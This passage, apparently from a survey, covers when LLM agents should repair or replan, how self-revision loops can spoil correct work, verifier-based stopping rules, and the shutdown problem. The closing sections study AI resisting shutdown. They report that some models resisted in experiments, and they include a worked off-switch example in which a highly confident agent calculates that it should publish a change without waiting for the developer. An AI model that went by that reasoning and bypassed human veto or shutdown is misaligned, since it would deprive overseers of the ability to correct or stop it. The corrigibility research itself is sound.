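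The more often the world changes, the more mismatch Tewari's agent should tolerate between its plan and the world. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best in fast-changing worlds, which seems to contradict this, but those agents, tested in Tileworld, had to reconsider their plans to notice that anything had changed. Tewari's agent always knows how badly its plan fits and only has to decide whether a fix will last long enough to be worthwhile. In a fast-changing world, an agent may therefore do well to check its plan often but revise it only for larger faults. Tewari's proof that frequent changes justify more tolerance covers only two periods. In the longer model, the effect appeared in 22 of 25 sets of randomly drawn numbers.

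Repairs also accumulate. Tewari calls the number of repairs since the last fresh plan "patch debt" and assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to follow. The logout agent might add a step for the cache, then an exception for mobile users, then a workaround for the exception. Each repair takes less work than a new plan, but together they produce a plan that nobody would have designed. Once the burden of patch debt outweighs the extra work of replanning, the agent should make a new plan. If that burden levels off early, it can be best to keep repairing and never replan. The assumption can fail, because a good repair may simplify the plan and reduce the debt.

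An operator could turn this into a simple rule by requiring a new plan after a set number of repairs. The model gives no universal number, because the right one depends on how quickly repairs make the plan harder to work with.

### How far the evidence supports the model

Tewari tested his propositions with a separate program, which evaluated the basic model 1.6 million times and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it cannot show that the assumptions fit real agents. He ran no experiments with deployed agents and estimated none of the model's numbers from data. He works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

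A harness could easily log the resources that repairs and new plans use, and compare an old plan with its replacement. The loss of quality from repair is harder to measure, because someone has to try both repairing and replanning on the same disruption. The penalty for changing a plan is a policy choice, which the operator has to base on how much changes actually burden the people and agents affected.

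Experiments on plan repair long predate language-model agents. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) built a repair method on an existing planning program and compared it with planning from scratch. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could also produce it more efficiently. In one set of delivery problems, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9 percent of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0 percent for replanning. This stability is useful in settings such as warehouses and military operations. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives both as examples of places where many agents work at once and one agent's action can make another's plan fail.

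However, Tewari cites a proof by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is no more efficient than making a new one. Keeping old parts adds a constraint to the search, and the new plan may have to differ so much from the old one that looking for reusable parts wastes time.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes language models in a comparison of three systems. Each system received the same travel itineraries, in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. One set had 500 cases with a single disruption, 125 of which had no valid solution. Another had 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once.

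The replanning system calls a language model once to extract the traveller's requirements. A conventional solver then searches for an itinerary that meets them, ignoring the old one. The hierarchical repair system uses no language model. It arranges the accepted itinerary as a tree of tasks and sub-tasks, finds the action that fails and replans the task above it. If that does not work, it moves further up the tree. In the local editing system, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items, within a limited number of rounds.

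The table shows the results. The two language-model systems ran on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for single disruptions and the second is for several at once.

| | Replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 97.0% / 93.0% | 96.8% / 89.0% | 87.8% / 67.0% |
| Changes per successful revision | 6.6 / 9.1 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 2.1 |
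| Original itinerary kept | 65% / 57% | 93% / 87% | 93% / 86% |
| Tokens per case | 1,369 / 1,594 | none | 23,469 / 67,631 |

No strategy was best on every measure. After single disruptions, replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one case in 500, but replanning made more than six times as many changes. A traveller who has already told friends which hotel to meet at would prefer the repair. After several disruptions, replanning with Gemini succeeded most often. With two other language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, its success rate fell to 85.5 and 84.0 percent, below that of hierarchical repair. Hierarchical repair finished half of the 200 cases in about two seconds, but 12 ran into the 300-second time limit.

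Recognizing an impossible task proved to be a separate skill from finding a new plan. With DeepSeek, replanning solved 338 of the 375 solvable single-disruption cases and local editing solved 318. But replanning recognized only 85 of the 125 impossible ones, while local editing recognized them all, so replanning did worse overall.

Tewari thinks these results match his model, because replanning did better only when the damage was deep and the planner strong. The token counts fit the model less well. He assumes that the effort of a repair starts from zero and grows with the damage, so that shallow repairs take less effort than a new plan. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, local editing used 17 times as many tokens as replanning after a single disruption. At that ratio, a designer who cared only about tokens and success would replan even when the damage was shallow, and stability would be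 the only reason to consider local editing.

Yuan and colleagues caution that their systems differ in the feedback they receive, the options they may consider and the number of attempts they get, as well as in the scope of revision. The replanning system was also not instructed to stay close to the old itinerary. A system that searched all possible plans and was penalized for each change might combine high success with few changes. Yuan and colleagues define this ideal, a valid plan with the fewest possible edits, but none of their three systems is designed to find it. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the instability comes from replanning itself and how much from the lack of a penalty for changes.

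### Actions that the agent cannot undo

The travellers in Yuan and colleagues' cases had not yet set out, so every part of the trip could still be changed. An agent in the middle of a task has already acted. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that the reversibility of those actions limits how far an agent can change course, however good its planning. In the cases they study, the user changes the requirements during a run, but the agent decides how much of its work to undo.

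Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | Cost if the new plan conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing outside the agent) | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | The cost of undoing it, usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | An unavoidable cost |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new requirements |

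The losses follow almost directly from the definitions, so the argument helps locate the problem more than it reveals anything new. A stronger model might avoid sending a mistaken email, but it is no better than a weaker one at unsending it. In Tewari's terms, an irreversible action lowers *V*, the value of the best plan still available, and neither repair nor replanning can restore the lost value.

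Zhai and colleagues derive from this a rule for how far back the agent should go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new requirements and returns to the point just before it. It keeps everything before that point, undoes or compensates for later actions where it can, and replans the rest. If going further back never saves effort, as they assume, restarting at this point takes the least effort.

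They tested the rule on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and another language model scoring the results from 1 to 5. Each change of requirements contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. Agents that followed the rule scored 3.07 on average, those that undid everything and started again scored 3.17, and those that added the new requirement and carried on scored 2.78. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. Agents that followed the rule discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for those that started again.

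The rule preserved completed work but did not save computation. Runs under the rule used about 137,000 tokens and full restarts about 117,000, including scoring and conflict checks. A restart may be just as good if the discarded actions are private drafts, but each booking or message to other people that the agent preserves spares somebody a cancellation or a correction. The benefit also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the rule scored only 0.03 points higher than simply carrying on. All the tools were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well agents would compensate for actions in real services.

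Zhai and colleagues recommend giving tools a way to undo what they do and postponing irreversible steps. Suppose the logout agent's plan includes deleting old session records from the live database, which has no backup. A review of the plan can save the records only if it happens before the deletion. A designer who allows the agent few reviews should therefore reserve one for just before any irreversible step.

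## Revising its own work: when another round does harm

If the agent rewrites a correct patch to the logout function and introduces an error without noticing, it will hand over the worse version. The harness can save every version, which makes rewriting the function look much safer than deleting session records, but a saved version is useful only if someone can tell that it was better.

### From self-feedback to spoiled answers

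Two early studies reported gains from self-revision. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a model criticize its own output and rewrite it in response. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn and colleagues had an agent write down what went wrong in one attempt and read the notes before the next. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models without outside feedback could spoil correct answers. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 of its answers were right after it reviewed them once.

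In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates from these totals that GPT-4 corrected at most 9 answers, since only 9 were wrong at first, and spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, the total rose to 195, so GPT-4 could repair some of its mistakes once something else had identified them.

The repair rate of a round of revision, *a*, is the probability that the round makes wrong work correct. The damage rate, *b*, is the probability that it makes correct work wrong.

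Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models their own answers back to revise, with no outside feedback. Combining the results for all five models, revision raised the average score on every benchmark. The rates behind the averages vary enormously, as these examples calculated from their published shares show:

| Task and model | Correct before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Correct after |
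|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Expert-level exam, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On the exam, revision turned about three quarters of Claude Haiku's correct answers into wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Models gained most where they could check an answer against explicit conditions, as in the logic puzzles.

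Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found less favourable results for 29 open-weight models. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 in reading comprehension. Revision could also spoil correct answers even when overall accuracy rose sharply. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17 to 43 percent on school mathematics but spoiled 44 of the 230 answers it had right at first. Zhang could check only two of the 82 results against complete records, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Self-correction can therefore help current models, despite what the 2023 result might suggest, but it is not safe to apply everywhere.

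### Where repeated revision leads

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use the two rates to model what happens over many rounds. Let *Q* be the share of work that is correct. If the agent revises everything, the share after one round is

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *Q*)*a*

The first term is the correct work that survives, and the second is the wrong work that the round repairs. The round changes *Q* by (1 − *Q*)*a* − *Qb*, which is zero when *Q* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*). On average, another round helps when *Q* is below that level and does harm when it is above.

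Each round also multiplies *Q*'s distance from this level by 1 − *a* − *b*, so repeated revision brings *Q* towards *a*/(*a* + *b*) wherever it starts. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models accuracy the same way, with the gap to a final level shrinking by a constant factor every round.

Suppose the repair rate is 0.3 and the damage rate is 0.1. The limit is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent.

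| Rounds of revision | Work that starts 90% correct | Work that starts 40% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 84% | 54% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Limit | 75% | 75% |

No fixed number of review rounds suits both weak and strong work. Two rounds improve weak work by 22.4 percentage points but worsen strong work by 9.6. An operator who requires an agent to always review twice therefore improves its results on hard tasks but worsens some of its results on easy ones.

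The better an agent's first drafts are, the less damage it can afford to do when revising them. According to Reitich, revision improves the work only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *Q*/(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the share of the work that is already correct. That multiplier is 3 when 75 percent of the work is correct and 19 when 95 percent is. At 95 percent, a damage rate above about 5 percent makes the work worse overall even if the agent repairs every mistake.

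Stronger models may also have more trouble correcting the mistakes they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that these models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of errors by GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68 percent of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected about 20 percent in the first round and then stopped improving. This remains a hypothesis because the comparison covers so few models.

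### How the pass rate can mislead

While it works, an agent usually sees the verifier's verdict and not whether the work is really correct. Let *f* be the probability that the verifier accepts wrong work, and *m* the probability that it rejects correct work. The share of work that passes is

*P* = *f* + *JQ*, where *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

*J* measures how well the verifier tells correct work from wrong work. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts both equally often. If *J* is close to 0, a large fall in correctness hardly changes the pass rate.

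Wu and colleagues warn that the pass rate can rise while correctness falls. With fixed error rates and a positive *J*, this cannot happen on average, because *P* and *Q* then move in the same direction. It can happen if the verifier's error rates change during the loop, which is plausible because revisions made in response to its objections remove the mistakes it detects and leave the ones it misses. Suppose the verifier always accepts 90 percent of correct work, but the share of wrong work it accepts grows from 20 to 60 percent over two rounds. For the work that starts 90 percent correct, correctness falls to 80.4 percent while the pass rate rises from 83 to 84 percent.

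If a loop stops at the first acceptance, each extra round also gives the verifier another chance to accept wrong work, even when the verifier's error rates stay fixed. If the verifier accepts wrong work one time in five, independently each time, an agent that produces five wrong versions has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of getting one accepted. Some of the additional work accepted through more rounds is therefore wrong.

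Real verifiers can accept far more than one in five wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Across five datasets, the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers.

### A stopping rule

Wu and colleagues propose a rule called VRR-Stop (from "verify, repair, repeat") that decides after each round whether another is worthwhile:

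1. The harness asks the verifier about the current version eight times and counts the acceptances.
2. It uses the count to update *q*, the probability that this version is correct.
3. It calculates the expected gain from another round, (1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*.
4. If the gain is positive, the agent revises, and the harness carries the new probability, *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*, into the next check. Otherwise the agent submits the current version.

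The agent therefore stops once *q* reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), or when it has used its maximum number of rounds. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, as before, so the threshold is 0.75. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 80 percent of correct work and 40 percent of wrong work, and that 60 percent of first drafts are correct. If the verifier accepts the work five times out of eight, *q* is 0.64 and the agent should revise, for an expected gain of 4.4 percentage points. An agent that followed a simple majority vote would stop here. With six acceptances, *q* is 0.91, and another round would lose 6.6 points on average.

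**Calibration.** To use the rule, the harness needs estimates of the repair and damage rates, the verifier's two error rates and the share of first drafts that are correct. Wu and colleagues estimate the repair and damage rates from up to 300 pairs of versions, before and after a revision, with each version labeled correct or incorrect. They estimate the verifier's error rates without labels, using a statistical procedure that sorts versions into two overlapping groups by how many acceptances each received and treats the group with more acceptances as the correct one. This works only if the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong work differ enough for two groups to appear.

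**When the sign is known.** Rough estimates can be enough, because the decision depends only on whether the gain is positive or negative. If the estimated gain is 4 points with a margin of error of 3, the agent should revise. With a margin of 6, the data don't show whether the gain is positive. The sign is hard to determine when the verifier discriminates poorly or the true gain is close to zero. In a simplified version of the loop, halving either *J* or the size of the gain quadruples the calibration data needed. In simulations, the rule got the sign wrong 18.3 percent of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the gain was within 10 points of zero, compared with 1.4 percent when *J* was above 0.4 or the gain was more than 30 points from zero. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues acted on the estimated sign without checking the margin of error.

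For cases where calibration is unreliable, they propose a fallback rule, VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates. The harness keeps the current version unless a later one receives at least five more acceptances, out of a possible eight. A version with four acceptances can't be replaced, because a rival would need nine. The rule is very conservative, and in most cases the agent will submit its first draft.

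### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested both rules on mathematics, programming and tool use, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (small by 2026 standards) from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families. In most settings the same model wrote, checked and revised the work.

Their best-known result comes from a stress setting designed to make revision harmful. The revising model received a copy of the problem with a number or condition changed, while the verifier saw the original. In one case, the verifier accepted the correct first answer, 75 dollars, in only four of eight votes. The altered copy said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so the model changed the answer to 40 dollars, which the verifier accepted in six of eight votes. Over five rounds, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one at least once on 55 percent of the 500 problems. The verifier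 accepted 24 percent of these damaging revisions by majority vote.

In this setting, 11.6 percent of answers were correct after five fixed rounds of revision. VRR-Stop, which averaged 0.72 rounds, got 72.2 percent correct, a gain of 60.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 56.0 to 65.0). Never revising gave 70.0 percent, so almost all of that gain came from avoiding harmful revisions. VRR-Stop's 2.2-point advantage over never revising could be chance.

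The table gives the share of correct final answers in this setting and six others. In every row marked "stress", the revising model received altered problems.

| Setting | No revision | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen 3B, ordinary | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| School mathematics, Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
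| School mathematics, Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| School mathematics, Llama 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen 7B | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Single tool calls, Qwen 7B | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the ordinary setting, five fixed rounds beat both rules. The repair rate was 0.42 and the damage rate only 0.02, so the limit was about 95 percent and there was little reason to stop. On a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks, both rates were below 0.05 and all the policies did about equally well. Much of the danger of fixed rounds therefore comes from high damage rates, which were between 0.62 and 0.94 in the six settings where five rounds did harm.

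VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama 8B, which accepted 39 percent of correct answers and 36 percent of wrong ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The calibration estimated that it accepted 92 percent of correct answers. Each rejection therefore counted as strong evidence of an error, and the rule led the agent to revise correct answers repeatedly. By Wu and colleagues' own formula, the estimate makes the agent too doubtful of its answers, although they write that it made the agent too confident. More calibration data made things worse by moving the estimated rate of false rejection from 27 percent to 8 percent, further from the true rate of 61 percent. The fallback avoided nearly all of this loss.

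Part of VRR-Stop's success in the main stress setting may also be luck. The same rule scored 69.4 percent with the true rates and 69.0 percent with verifier error rates estimated from labelled examples. If better information leads to worse results, the model behind the rule does not fit the loop very well.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round, but in the main stress setting they did not. The first-round rates were 0.32 for repair and 0.79 for damage, which imply that accuracy would settle at 28.9 percent, but only 11.6 percent of answers were correct after five rounds. In the ordinary setting, the repair rate fell from 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent repairs the easy mistakes first, leaving the hard ones.

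When rates change during a run, the best stopping point can also fall in the middle. Wu and colleagues built such a case by cutting the first answers short and then altering the problems from the third round onwards. Correctness rose from 45 to 87 percent in two rounds, then fell to 12 percent by the sixth. VRR-Stop, which relies on rates from the first round, ended at 69 percent. It compares stopping now with running one more round and does not predict sudden changes.

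An operator also can't assume that repair and damage rates measured on one set of tasks will hold on another. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of mixed difficulty, then predicted results for each level of difficulty. Predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points when each level had its own rates. Results also depend on how the revision instruction is worded. Zhang tried five instructions on the same initial answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the instructions that pushed the model hardest to change its answer increased damage more than repair.

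The stopping rule also treats the verifier's eight votes as independent. With the verifier in the worked example, one acceptance doubles the odds that the work is correct, and eight independent acceptances multiply them by 256. But if the model misreads the problem the same way each time, eight acceptances provide little more evidence than one, and the agent greatly overestimates the odds that its work is correct.

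Using a second model as verifier solves this only if it is accurate and its errors differ from the first model's. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) compared verifiers on repairs to short Python programs, setting each to accept 70 percent of the patches. For two Qwen models, 4 to 5 percent of the accepted patches were wrong, but the models tended to accept the same wrong ones (a correlation of 0.64). A DeepSeek model's errors were almost unrelated to theirs, but 24 percent of the patches it accepted were wrong.

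### What a reliable test changes

If the verifier is a test that never errs, and the harness ends the loop as soon as the work passes, the agent never revises correct work, so the damage rate doesn't matter. After *t* rounds, the share of correct work is 1 − (1 − *Q*)(1 − *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>. With a repair rate of 0.3, work that starts 40 percent correct reaches 58 percent after one round and 70.6 percent after two. Work that starts 90 percent correct reaches 93 percent and then 95.1 percent. More rounds can't reduce the share of correct work, so the only reasons to limit them are time and money.

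Programming comes closest to this ideal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes code as the area where outside feedback is easiest to get and clearest, because programs run and tests pass or fail. Formal logic allows similar feedback. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into logic programs and revised them in a loop that could detect when a program failed to compile or had no solution. Average accuracy was 54.6 percent without revision and 78.0 percent with it.

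A model that sees test reports can still break working programs if it has to keep revising them. Gao and colleagues made a Qwen model revise each of 30 faulty programs three times, whether or not the program already worked. Even with up-to-date test reports, the share of correct programs fell from 82.0 percent after the first revision to 67.3 percent after the second. By the end, 16 percent of runs had produced a correct patch and then lost it. Reitich found a smaller effect when a Llama model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material from another model. Even a much better verifier does not prevent this harm if the agent must revise regardless. Wu and colleagues used a verifier with a *J* of 0.805, and five forced rounds still reduced correct mathematics answers from 72.7 to 9.7 percent.

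The harness therefore has to stop when the tests pass or keep the last version that passed. Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs. When the run stopped as soon as the model marked its work as finished, 29.5 percent of the accepted patches were wrong. Requiring the patch to also pass the tests available to the agent reduced this to 2.4 percent. The share of runs that ended with a correct, accepted patch rose from 70.3 to 77.8 percent, and the average number of revisions rose from 1.03 to 1.55.

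Gao and colleagues also tried a gate in live runs. The harness accepted a new version only if it passed a separate set of tests, and otherwise kept the old one. The model broke 13 of 135 initially correct programs without the gate and none with it, but all 13 came from three tasks, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish the benefit. The gate also reduced successful repairs of faulty programs from 100 to 93 out of 135. A model sometimes has to go through a worse version to reach a better one, and it can't do that if the gate rejects every failing version. In whole software projects, the agents finished too few repairs to establish whether the gate had any effect.

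A test result is also reliable only for the version the harness tested. In one program, the model had correctly changed a letter shift from 12 places to 4. When it then received the old failure report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. A larger Qwen model broke 34 of 135 correct programs after reading outdated reports, compared with 4 after reading current ones. It broke 17 after reading irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the harm came from giving the model more to read. Gao and colleagues recommend attaching a digital fingerprint of the code to every report, so the harness can discard any report about another version.

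Tests can also miss errors. If the logout test covers only sessions that began on a desktop computer, a patch that fails on phones will pass it, and the gate will then keep the faulty patch. Tests that the agent writes itself are even riskier, because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The survey on self-improvement describes this as a known problem when models write tests alongside their code.

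Some models also make poor use of correct feedback. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links in their answers work. Only 0.6 percent of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead, compared with 7.5 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under complicated restrictions, gave models detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of them, and OpenAI's o3 only 19 percent. If a model can repair almost none of its errors, more rounds of revision achieve little, even with a perfect test.

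No such test exists for much of what agents produce, such as summaries and recommendations. Zhang used signals from the first answer alone, such as the model's confidence, to try to predict whether revising it would help. For one Qwen model on reading comprehension, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only the answers that the predictor selected raised it to 86.0. For another Qwen model on causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the test questions were always separate from those used to build the predictor. Building a predictor also requires examples with known answers, so an operator without a test still has to pay people to judge some of the work.

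## Deciding whether to go on

The logout agent's continuation decision is whether to keep working, stop or hand the task over to the developer. Stopping rules for revision cover only part of this decision. An estimate that another round won't help is useful only if the agent acts on it, despite being told to make the test pass. Research on whether AI systems would let people switch them off explains why an agent might keep going anyway. More recent experiments measure how well models detect that a run is going badly.

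### Why finishing gives an agent a reason to continue

Suppose a company trains an agent with a reward of 1 for making a test pass and 0 otherwise. If the agent stops while the test still fails, it gets 0, so continuing is the better choice even when its chance of success is one in a thousand. If the company also subtracted a little reward for every token, the agent would do better to stop once its chance of success became low enough.

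The same reasoning applies when a person wants to end the run, because an agent that is switched off can't finish its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that chooses whatever makes success most likely therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no instinct for survival.

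*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews theorems that extend this argument to most possible goals. In these theorems, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. If an agent can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a random reward, shutdown has only a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest reward. The agent will therefore usually do better by avoiding it.

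Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that training doesn't assign rewards at random. An agent that has learned to honour requests in familiar situations will probably honour similar requests in new ones. It may also have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and these can outweigh its reason to keep running. Some current models have resisted shutdown in artificial experiments, though clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance.

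These objections weaken the prediction that capable agents will resist their operators. They matter less for the logout agent, because it can waste an afternoon on a hopeless repair without disobeying anyone.

### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues described an agent that people can correct. As Thorstad lists their conditions, such an agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
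- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The shutdown problem is how to build a useful agent that lets people shut it down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower version, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to cause or prevent the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A program that does nothing would meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is in meeting all three together.

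One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps working. It then has a reason to avoid being shut down if shutdown brings 8, and a reason to press the shutdown button itself if shutdown brings 12. It has neither reason only if the two rewards are exactly equal, and they stop being equal as soon as its prospects change, for example because the repair is nearly finished.

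*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, which show that this difficulty is general. Under seemingly harmless conditions, an agent will almost always have a preference about when it shuts down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe an agent that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

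In their game, the agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the logout agent could publish a repair immediately. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the repair works, which would be worth +40 to the company, and a 40 percent chance that it locks customers out, which would be worth −50.

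- Publishing at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a developer who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

The agent should wait, because the developer's veto prevents an expected loss of 20. That gives the agent a reason to preserve the veto even without a reward for obedience.

Developers make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that the developer judges wrongly, whether by blocking a good repair or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

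24(1 − *e*) − 20*e* = 24 − 44*e*

With an error rate of 10 percent, this comes to 19.6, still far better than publishing at once. The two options are equal when 24 − 44*e* = 4, at an error rate of about 45 percent. Above that, the agent does better to publish without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

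The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the repair will work. If the agent gives this a probability of *p*, publishing is worth 90*p* − 50 and waiting for a reliable developer is worth 40*p*. Waiting is better by 50(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as *p* approaches 1.

| Agent's confidence that the repair works | Publish at once | Wait for a reliable developer | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
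|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 45% |
| 80% | 22 | 32 | 24% |
| 90% | 31 | 36 | 12% |
| 99% | 39.1 | 39.6 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

An agent that is 99 percent confident should bypass a developer who errs only one time in fifty. Once the agent is certain, waiting for the developer can't improve the result, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person sends the agent a signal about their preferences. If the person is fallible, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

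The calculation uses the agent's own confidence, which may be wrong. If the agent is 99 percent confident that its repairs will work, but they work only 60 percent of the time, it calculates a benefit of 0.5 from waiting for a reliable developer when the true benefit is 20.

Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not solve this. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain agent has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

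The basic game also assigns no penalty to waiting. If the delay until the developer returns from lunch carries a penalty of 10, the agent should wait for a reliable developer only when 50(1 − *p*) is more than 10, that is, when its confidence, *p*, is below 80 percent. A larger penalty for using human attention lowers that threshold. A designer can use this penalty to set when an agent should ask, provided that the agent's confidence is accurate.

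The game is also limited to a single decision, in which the person's choice is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide. The agent must also already be trying to do what is best for the person, which training may fail to achieve.

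Thorstad uses similar reasoning to argue against the claim that shutdown is a hard problem. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent new information, since people who urgently want to stop it probably know of some danger. An agent that cares at all about people's wishes may therefore comply, even if it would have preferred to continue without the request, though Thornley's proposal is for agents that do not care enough to comply.

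### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley regards training an agent to do what people want as the first line of defence, and training it to dislike resisting shutdown as the second. Both goals depend on complicated human preferences, so training may get them wrong. He proposes a simpler condition as a third line, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown.

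He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose an agent can write an analysis that scores 3 or 5 if it shuts down early, and 7 or 9 if it shuts down late. A POST agent always chooses 5 over 3 and 9 over 7. It chooses at random between an early 5 and a late 9, and between an early 5 and a late 7. No single scale of value can represent these choices, because the early 5 would have to be worth exactly as much as both the late 9 and the late 7, and then the agent would have no reason to choose 9 over 7.

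Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete, and Thornley avoids the theorems because they assume complete preferences. If an agent with an ordinary scale of value is indifferent between stopping and continuing, any small improvement to continuing will make it prefer to continue, whereas a POST agent will still choose at random however large the improvement is.

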